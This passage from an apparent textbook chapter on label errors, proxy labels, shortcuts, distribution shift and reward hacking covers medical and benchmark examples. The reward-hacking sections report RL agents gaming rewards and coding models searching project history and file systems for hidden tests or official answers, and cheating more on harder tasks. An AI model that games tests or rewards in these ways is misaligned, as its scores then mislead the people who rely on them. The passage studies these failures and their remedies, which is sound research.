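The choice of label nearly doubles the share of Black patients, even though all three models predict all the outcomes reasonably well. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore defend any of them.

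The doctors' review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients by score alone. The difference could be due to chance.

### Labels that are wrong

Developers have long known that training labels contain mistakes, but they tend to trust the labels in test sets, which they use to compare models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. A model predicted the label of each item without having trained on that item. A program used these predictions to estimate how often people confuse each pair of classes, such as tigers and cheetahs, and flagged the most suspicious labels. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged item in most of the sets,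 and each item in a random sample of those flagged in the two largest. An item counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with its label.

The workers confirmed about half of the flags. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in the test sets were wrong, ranging from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to about 10 percent for a large collection of sketches. In ImageNet, 2,916 of 50,000 pictures were mislabeled, or about 6 percent. When experts reviewed a sample of the pictures that the program had not flagged, they objected to 16 percent of the labels, which puts the total closer to 20 percent. In more than half of those cases, though, the picture showed two things and the label named only one.

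Removing the label errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole, but correcting the labels almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled pictures alone. On those pictures, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. One possible explanation is that large networks had learned the annotators' habitual mistakes, and another is that researchers had spent years choosing designs by their scores on the flawed labels. The size of the reversal is uncertain because a network related to ResNet-18 flagged the suspicious pictures and generated the proposed labels, which may have favoured similar networks.

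Audits of current language model benchmarks find many more flaws, but they also count ambiguous questions and bad tests, so the figures are not directly comparable. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert questions from many disciplines. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed only 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, so the original had understated their ability. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the research organisation Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems in its mathematics benchmark in June 2026, correcting 135 and removing 12.

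In programming benchmarks, automatic tests take the place of the label. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Some tests reject correct programs for lacking details that were never in the instructions. Others check so little that incomplete programs pass. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 percent, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark after finding flaws in its predecessor, withdrew the recommendation.

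AI systems now write some of the reference answers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a test of medical calculations in which GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and a faulty program had counted one feature twice. Another question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low. That question has no right answer, so the paper's proposed fix is to change its label to "not answerable" and give credit to models that decline to answer.

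Checking every label by hand takes a lot of work, so auditors use models' answers to decide which labels to check. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the official one. A check of about 1,000 of these found that most of the official answers were right (653), while 238 were wrong.

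In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) also considered which models disagree with a label. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones, so a label they match less often is probably faulty. Across seven benchmarks and 114 models, 81 percent of the items flagged this way had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Many errors came from older datasets that developers had copied into new benchmarks without checking. The method can still miss a wrong label when the strongest models give the same wrong answer.

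Some labels have no clear standard of correctness. HH-RLHF is a public collection of human judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers use such judgements to train reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer and supply the reward in RL. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), an AI model checked suspicious cases among 8,552 test pairs and confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three AI judges agreed that 118 of these were errors, and all three agreed on only 38.

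### A loss that weighs errors wrongly

Suppose the hospital's X-ray classifier has correct labels and gives accurate probabilities. The hospital still has to decide how high the probability of pneumonia must be before the tool flags a scan. Say that a missed pneumonia costs 50 units of harm, a false alarm costs 1, and correct decisions cost nothing. For a patient with probability $p$ of pneumonia, the expected costs are:

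$$\text{no flag: } 50p \qquad\qquad \text{flag: } 1 \times (1-p)$$

Flagging is better when $50p > 1-p$, or $p > 1/51$, which is about 2 percent. In general, the threshold is the loss for a false alarm divided by the sum of the losses for a false alarm and a miss. The usual 50 percent threshold is right only if both errors have the same loss, as they do under the 0-1 loss.

If a missed case counts as 50 and a false alarm as 1, leaving the scan unflagged for a patient with a 10 percent chance of pneumonia has an expected harm of $0.10 \times 50 = 5$. Flagging it has an expected harm of $0.90 \times 1 = 0.9$. A tool with a 50 percent threshold would leave the scan unflagged, even though that has more than five times the expected harm. Among 1,000 such patients, it would miss 100 cases of pneumonia while avoiding 900 false alarms.

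The hospital can change the threshold without retraining the model, but it first has to correct the probabilities for the disease rate among its own patients. Without this correction, a tool trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients would flag far too many scans. The developers can instead account for the greater harm of a missed pneumonia during training, by multiplying the loss for each one by 50. This raises the model's outputs, so the hospital should then keep the 50 percent threshold, because lowering it as well would count that harm twice.

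The weights given to the two kinds of error are judgements. If a missed pneumonia is treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 50 times, the threshold rises from about 2 percent to 1/21, or about 5 percent, and the decision changes only for patients whose estimated risk of pneumonia is between those two values. The harm from a false alarm also grows once radiologists have a long queue, because each extra flag delays the diagnosis of someone who is ill.

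### Why RL finds the flaws

A classifier in training can't change its labels. It may learn systematic errors in them, as large networks seem to have done on ImageNet, but its outputs can't add new ones. In RL, by contrast, the system's actions help determine what the reward measures.

Suppose the hospital rewards its scan-ordering policy for correct diagnoses, deducts points for radiation, and counts a diagnosis as correct unless a later CT contradicts it. At first the policy orders CTs more or less at random. When a patient doesn't get a CT, nothing can contradict the diagnosis, so the policy earns full points with no deduction for radiation. Training makes the choices that earned more reward more likely, so the policy gradually stops ordering CTs for the patients whose diagnoses are most doubtful. Its score rises while more patients go home with the wrong diagnosis. This is reward hacking,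 which requires no intention to cheat or understanding of the hospital's aims.

Economists describe the general problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Part of the effect is purely statistical. Let a policy's score $S$ be its true quality $V$ plus an independent error $E$, where both follow bell curves around zero with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. Then:

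$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s$$

If the variances are equal, on average half of a high score reflects quality and half is luck. Choosing the policy with the highest score still helps, because that policy is better than average. The problem is worse when the behaviour that raises the score lowers the quality. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can now earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The link between bleach and cleanliness depended on the robot using bleach only to clean.

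OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a classic case, an RL system that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the way and none directly for progress. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. A supervised model trained to imitate recordings of human players would probably have finished the race, since most people try to.

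Current language models show similar behaviour when they write software. Developers often train them by RL to produce code that passes a set of tests, and a model can sometimes pass by finding the answer on the computer. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models unseen programming problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find them anyway, mainly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some went on to inspect the underlying storage or search the whole file system for hidden tests. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in RL environments that did leak answers, although the experiment observed only the finished models, not their training.

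*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) supports a link between RL and exploits. Among 13 models that used software tools, the rate of exploits ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained heavily by RL. The related model DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 0.6 percent. This is only one pair of models, and the zero for Claude shows that RL doesn't always lead to a high rate. But models with rates near zero on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, so a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on difficult ones. More recently, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

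### Remedies for labels and losses

Relabelling can work well when a better measure exists. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker of the hospital software, the company repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, and kept the same inputs and training procedure. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

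The new label is still a proxy, because a record of chronic conditions contains only those a doctor has diagnosed. People who rarely see a doctor therefore look healthier than they are. The 84 percent figure has the same weakness because it is based on the same kind of diagnoses.

Developers may not need a full study to choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the cost problem. The method identified the less biased label using 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, but it can compare only recorded outcomes.

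Cost-sensitive losses penalize serious errors more heavily, which helps when the label is right but doesn't correct a bad proxy. If the hospital software had been trained with errors on expensive patients weighted fifty times as heavily, it would still have ranked people by cost. Someone must also decide how much weight each harm gets, and a hospital that pays for false alarms but not for illnesses it misses in patients at home may choose weights that suit its budget.

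An outcome audit compares a model's outputs with what later happened to people, and can reveal a faulty proxy that a test against the original labels would miss. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had the software's inputs, its objective and the patients' medical records. Outside researchers rarely get such access to commercial systems. Records can also lack some outcomes, for instance when a patient whom the classifier cleared goes to another hospital. Auditors also have to check the right groups separately, because a good average can hide bad results for a small group.

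### Remedies for rewards

For the boat, designers could change how the reward pays for progress. DeepMind (2020) notes that extra rewards for intermediate steps can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means giving every position $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and paying the boat for the change in value when it moves to $s'$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a long run, with the usual discount $\gamma$, the intermediate values in the sum of these extra rewards cancel, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every route from $s_0$ gets the same total extra reward, so circling brings no advantage. This keeps the extra rewards from distorting the main one, but it can't help if the main reward is itself wrong or if, as in OpenAI's account of the game, there is no direct reward for finishing.

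Developers train reward models on human judgements when nobody can write the goal as a formula. Better labels improve these models, but the policy still moves towards whatever they score too highly. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, for instance by taking the lowest, so that a policy has to satisfy all of them. This fails if the rewards share a flaw, for example if three reward models all score longer answers higher and so reward padding.

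Developers can also keep a stricter measure out of training and use it only as a check. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers trained four small language models to program, with a reward based on tests that the models could fool. A second, strict evaluator judged the same programs but never influenced the reward. The difference between the two pass rates estimates how much of the apparent success is fake:

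$$\text{gap} = \rho_{\text{leaky}} - \rho_{\text{strict}}$$

A strict evaluator can have its own loopholes, and the gap doesn't show hacks that fool both. The gap also becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting their training until it looks small, because it then becomes a target too. Finding a hack doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in small simulated worlds where the visible reward left out a hidden safety objective. The models earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden objective, and further RL did not correct this.

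A third approach limits how far the system can pursue its reward. Capping the reward makes rare strategies with enormous payoffs less attractive, but a cleaning robot can still earn the maximum by closing its eyes. Another common method subtracts a penalty for moving away from a starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A small $\beta$ leaves room for hacks, and a large one blocks real improvements as well as hacks. The method relies on a well-behaved starting policy. In the simulated worlds, the language models exploited the visible reward before any training on those tasks, so penalising departures from that behaviour would help preserve it.

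Engineers can also close the loopholes. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent, without reducing success on the tasks. This works for loopholes that somebody has found, but it doesn't change the model's tendency to look for exploits. In Gui's experiment, nearly every model still searched for the answers even though they were out of reach.

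## Right answers for the wrong reasons

A diagnostic model can pass every test on data from the hospital that supplied its training data while relying on a clue unrelated to the disease. Such a clue is called a shortcut. It predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what makes that answer right. Shortcuts can arise even when the labels and the loss are sound, because several rules often fit the training data and only some of them work elsewhere. Similarly, an RL agent can learn to skilfully pursue something that merely coincided with its reward during training.

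### How training settles on a rule

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints "PORTABLE" in a corner of each scan. In an archive of 200 scans, every scan of a patient with pneumonia shows both a shadow on the lung and this marker, and no scan of a healthy patient shows either. The hospital then buys more portable machines and uses them for half of all patients, sick or healthy.

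| Shadow | Marker | Diagnosis | Scans in archive | Scans after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pneumonia | 100 | 50 |
| Yes | No | Pneumonia | 0 | 50 |
| No | Yes | Healthy | 0 | 50 |
| No | No | Healthy | 100 | 50 |

At least four rules fit the archive perfectly:

| The classifier marks "pneumonia" if it finds | Accuracy in archive | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| a shadow | 100% | 100% |
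| a marker | 100% | 50% |
| a shadow and a marker | 100% | 75% |
| a shadow or a marker | 100% | 75% |

The loss is zero for all four, so it does not favour the first. Which one the network learns depends on its design, its random starting values and the order of the examples. Training often favours whatever is easiest to learn, and a printed word is easier to learn than shadows because it looks the same on every scan, while shadows vary.

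Sometimes the shortcut fits the training data better than the intended rule. If 20 of 500 scans with pneumonia lack the marker and 20 of 500 healthy scans have it, the marker alone gives the right answer for 960 of the 1,000 scans, or 96 percent. If the shadows are ambiguous and give the right answer for only 90 percent, the marker rule has the lower loss, and more scans of the same kind won't change that. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case, in which colour matches the label in 98 percent of training examples and the link then reverses. A model trained the standard way, by minimising the average loss, fell to 14 percent accuracy, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85 percent.

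### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent at the other two. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

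A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai scans scored 0.931 on new scans from those two sources, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Ranking the same NIH and Mount Sinai test patients by hospital alone, without using their scans, scored 0.861. A second network identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of these scans, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

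To test whether the pneumonia model used this information, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5 percent of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.739 on scans from those hospitals and 0.732 on scans from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on scans from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the experiment is good evidence that the model used the hospital's identity as a shortcut.

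Testing at another hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can learn to find the drain instead of the collapse. Such a model would do well at any hospital that uses drains, but it would miss patients who haven't been treated yet. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found patterns consistent with both drains and scanner noise inside a recent pretrained medical model. Models that learn without labels can also pick up shortcuts.

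### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

Some misleading patterns are true of the patients in the data. In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one model, a list of readable rules, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of this prediction would have deprived them of the care that kept their risk low.

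Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. Caruana (2022) later noted that such a model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to predict what happens under usual care. It becomes dangerous when doctors use it to decide who gets that care.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They knew ways to correct the asthma pattern in a neural network, but they couldn't see what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared at low risk.

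Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients and a model that people can read as a set of graphs:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the predicted risk. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of inputs, $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $g$ converts a probability into a score. The asthma graph again showed lower risk, and an expert could delete or redraw it. The graphs for chronic lung disease and past chest pain looked suspicious for the same reason. On this dataset, the neural networks' AUC had been about 0.02 higher than that of logistic regression. The readable model achieved most of that improvement, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.843 for logistic regression.

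### Equal scores, different models

If several rules fit the training data equally well, two runs of the same training procedure may learn different ones. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and other chance elements. They then tested the copies on altered pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings.

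| Test pictures | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |

The altered pictures were hard for every copy, as the lower averages show. The scores were also more spread out, which shows that the copies had learned different rules. A copy's score on ordinary pictures hardly predicted its score on altered ones. Larger networks with far more pretraining were more accurate, but their copies also varied.

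The same happened with a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten copies behaved alike on photographs from familiar types of camera but diverged on a type absent from the training data. That test had only 287 images, though the increase in spread between copies was larger than chance would easily explain. A hospital that trains one copy and checks its accuracy only on familiar types of camera can't tell how well it will work on a new one.

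### Agents that pursue the wrong thing

In RL, ambiguous training data can lead to a whole sequence of wrong actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

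This is not reward hacking, because the reward was correct. The boat that circled in CoastRunners scored higher than human players, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on the reward it had trained on. A tester could still miss the fault, because agents sometimes run into coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with this fault collected the coin in 59 percent of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.5 percent.

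In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to get the most reward. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

The problem has the same source as in supervised learning. "Run right" and "reach the coin" earned equal rewards in every training level, just as the marker and the shadow both matched the label on every scan in the archive. When a classifier follows the marker, each error is a single wrong label that a radiologist can check against the scan, but an agent's moves may all look competent individually while leading to the wrong place.

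Suppose the hospital's scan-ordering policy was trained on patients so hard to diagnose that every extra scan was worth its cost. A policy that learned to collect scans would receive as much reward as one that learned to reach a diagnosis. With easier patients, the scan-collecting policy would keep ordering scans after the diagnosis was clear. Langosco and colleagues argue that such failures can be worse than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about bad situations that an agent would never reach if it got stuck.

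### Is "goal" the right word?

A sceptic can say that the CoinRun agent has no goal, only a habit of moving right and jumping over whatever is in the way, and that "shortcut" describes this well enough. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour and don't claim that the network plans or searches for ways to reach anything. Their definition compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$:

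$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

A formal definition of goal misgeneralisation compares two probabilities of the agent's path. The first averages over rewards $R$ that an agent might be pursuing, and the second over "devices" $d$, which are policies that pursue no goal. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the true reward and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable for an agent pursuing a reward than for a device. When a policy had memorised one route and got stuck, its path was more probable for a device.

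These sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger worlds, so for CoinRun the researchers had to infer the goal from experiments. "Run right" and "reach the end wall" both fitted the agent's behaviour. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which supports "run right". However, the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall. The two parts suggest different goals, so it is doubtful that the system has a single goal.

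The best reason to keep the word "goal" is that it helps predict behaviour. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner of a maze also went to that corner in new mazes, and "its goal is the corner" predicts this better than a list of moves. The word is much less useful for predicting behaviour in settings unlike those tested.

### Readable models and causal inputs

Readable models suit patient records better than scans. The pneumonia records had 46 named inputs, and a doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, but a scan has tens of thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. Zech and colleagues found the metal token with heatmaps, which highlight the regions that most affect an output, but they call such methods inexact. Deleting the asthma input may also fail if developers then retrain the model, because the model could learn the same pattern from a related input such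 as wheezing.

Causal feature selection keeps only inputs that cause the outcome, in the hope that they will still predict it when circumstances change. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks using tabular data on subjects such as health, work and education. In every task, models that used all available inputs were more accurate than models restricted to causes, in both the original setting and a new one. Training methods designed to find causal patterns did no better.

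Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the inputs labelled "causal" were themselves unstable between settings, while many of the others were stable. They simulated an outcome $y$ with one cause $x$ and several non-causal inputs $r$:

$$y = ax + s\,b^{\top}r + \text{noise}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ are fixed, and $s$ is 1 during training. Using all the inputs worked best when $s$ stayed at 1, but using only $x$ worked best when $s$ changed to −1. Selecting only causal inputs therefore helps when the non-causal links change a lot. In the tasks with the largest gaps, those links mostly didn't change much.

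Selecting only inputs that cause the outcome would not have solved either hospital problem. A shadow on an X-ray is an effect of pneumonia, so this selection would discard it. Asthma does raise the risk of death, so it would be kept, but the model would still treat it as lowering the risk because the inputs leave out the intensive care that asthma patients received.

### Training for the worst-off group

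Developers who know about a shortcut can divide the training data into groups by label and shortcut, and minimise the average loss in whichever group does worst:

$$\min_f \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$. In the archive of 1,000 scans, the marker rule has an average error of only 4 percent, but it gets all 20 unmarked pneumonia scans wrong. If the shadow rule errs on 10 percent of each group, its average and worst-group errors are both 10 percent, so plain training selects the marker rule and worst-group training selects the shadow rule.

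In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tried this on two image datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.

| Training | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | CelebA: average | CelebA: worst group |
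|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Plain, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Worst-group | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |

The formula alone did not help on CelebA because a large network can memorise its training pictures. The loss is then near zero in every group, so the worst group's loss is barely higher than the others'. Stopping training early prevents this, but average accuracy is about 3 to 4 points lower than with plain training.

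The method also needs examples where the shortcut fails. In the archive of 200 scans, two of the four groups are empty, so the marker rule has no errors in any group. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests a newer method with whole groups missing from training. The newer method outperformed the methods it was compared with, but its worst-group accuracy was only 59.6 percent.

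A few exceptions can make a large difference in RL too. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

### Stress tests

A stress test checks behaviour that ordinary test data can't reveal. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds, which the hospital could use as follows:

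- It compares accuracy between groups, such as patients with and without the marker.
- It measures accuracy on scans from another hospital or a new machine.
- It pastes the marker onto a healthy patient's scan and checks whether the output changes.

Copies with equal ordinary accuracy can differ a lot, so developers can train several and keep the one that does best, often without losing ordinary accuracy. Pasting in the marker would expose the shortcut directly, but only someone who already suspected the shortcut would think to try it.

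Average accuracy at a new hospital can also mislead. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,800 chest X-ray models. Those that were more accurate at the original hospitals were usually more accurate at a new one, with a correlation of 0.86. But on 55,000 of the new hospital's 71,433 images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate at the original hospitals tended to do worse. A program selected these images by searching for a negative correlation, which exaggerates the contrast. However, the pattern also held for models that the search had not used, and random selections of images didn't show it.

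### Do the remedies beat plain training?

On standard benchmarks, specialised methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts usually don't help. Salaudeen and colleagues cite several studies in which none consistently beat plain training. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes this to the benchmarks, most of which don't change the shortcut in a way that would hurt a model relying on it. This is the same dispute as over causal inputs, and the results are consistent if these methods help mainly when a shortcut weakens sharply or reverses.

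Alternatives to plain training give mixed results in tests with deliberate shortcuts. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that its method improved on plain training by 38.9 percent on Waterbirds and 49.5 percent on CelebA when data from the new setting were scarce, but some other methods did worse than plain training. In *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026), where models predict a number instead of a class, four ways of giving rare examples more weight produced worst-group errors of 0.49 to 0.58, compared with 0.50 for plain training.

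With more data, a method that looks for stable patterns can lose some of its advantage over plain training. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compares the two on handwritten digits whose colour is a shortcut. With 500 training examples, plain training reached 69 percent accuracy in the new setting and the stable-pattern method reached 72 percent. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90 and 91 percent.

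Evidence from models trained on huge collections of web data is harder to interpret. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that such collections may already contain the kinds of picture that testers treat as unfamiliar. If they do, good results on those pictures are still useful to someone who needs a model to recognise them, but they are weak evidence of how the model would handle a new kind. The amount of data alone doesn't determine which rule a model learns, either. A million more scans in which every sick patient has the marker and no healthy patient does would fit all four rules equally well, while a few hundred exceptions would push training towards the rule that uses the shadow.

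## Unfamiliar inputs and knowing when not to answer

A classifier that looks for the shadow and ignores the marker has learned the right rule, but it can still fail on patients who differ from those in the archive. The hospital can adapt the model to the new patients or let it pass doubtful cases to a doctor, but in either case someone or something must first notice that the patients are different.

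### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let $p$ be the distribution of scans $x$ and diagnoses $y$ in the training archive, and $q$ the distribution the classifier meets in use. A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The usual names for distribution shift depend on which factor changes:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
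|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $q(x) \neq p(x)$ | $q(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)$ | The hospital scans more elderly patients, but a given scan still means the same |
| Label | $q(y) \neq p(y)$ | $q(x \mid y) = p(x \mid y)$ | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on a scan |
| Concept | $q(y \mid x) \neq p(y \mid x)$ | Possibly $q(x) = p(x)$ | Doctors adopt a new definition of pneumonia, so the same scan gets a different label |

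*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) explains that correcting for a shift is impossible without an assumption about what has stayed the same. Assuming covariate shift suits problems in which the inputs cause the outcome, while assuming label shift suits diagnosis, because diseases cause symptoms. The wrong choice can do damage. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia only from whether the patient coughs. In a pneumonia epidemic, a cough becomes much stronger evidence of the disease, but a developer who assumes covariate shift would leave the predicted probability of pneumonia given a cough unchanged.

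Label shift can ruin a tool without changing how well it reads scans. Suppose the hospital's classifier flags 90 percent of patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and clears 90 percent of those without it (its specificity). The hospital uses it on 1,000 patients in a ward where 10 percent are ill, and then on 1,000 in a clinic where 1 percent are:

| | Ward, 10% ill | Clinic, 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
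| Ill patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
| Alarms that are right | 90 of 180 (50%) | 9 of 108 (8%) |
| All outputs that are right | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

Someone who tracked only accuracy would see 90 percent in both places. But in the clinic, eleven of every twelve alarms would be false, and the doctors might well stop reading them.

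### Why the errors are silent

Ordinary software often crashes or prints an error message when it gets an input it can't handle. A diagnostic classifier trained on adult scans divides its probability among the labels it was trained on, so a child's scan, or even a photograph of a cat, gets a diagnosis in the same format as any other. The hospital may not learn the correct diagnosis until weeks later, if ever, and its evidence that the tool works is a test score from the old data. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, notes that the error can be arbitrarily large if most of the inputs a system receives in use come from a region that the training data barely covered.

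Training makes this worse by trading accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one that treats military veterans or rural patients. Cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises.

Under pure label shift, the hospital can work out the new disease rate from the alarms alone. If a share $r$ of patients is ill, the classifier flags a share

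$$a = 0.9\,r + 0.1\,(1-r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{a - 0.1}{0.8}$$

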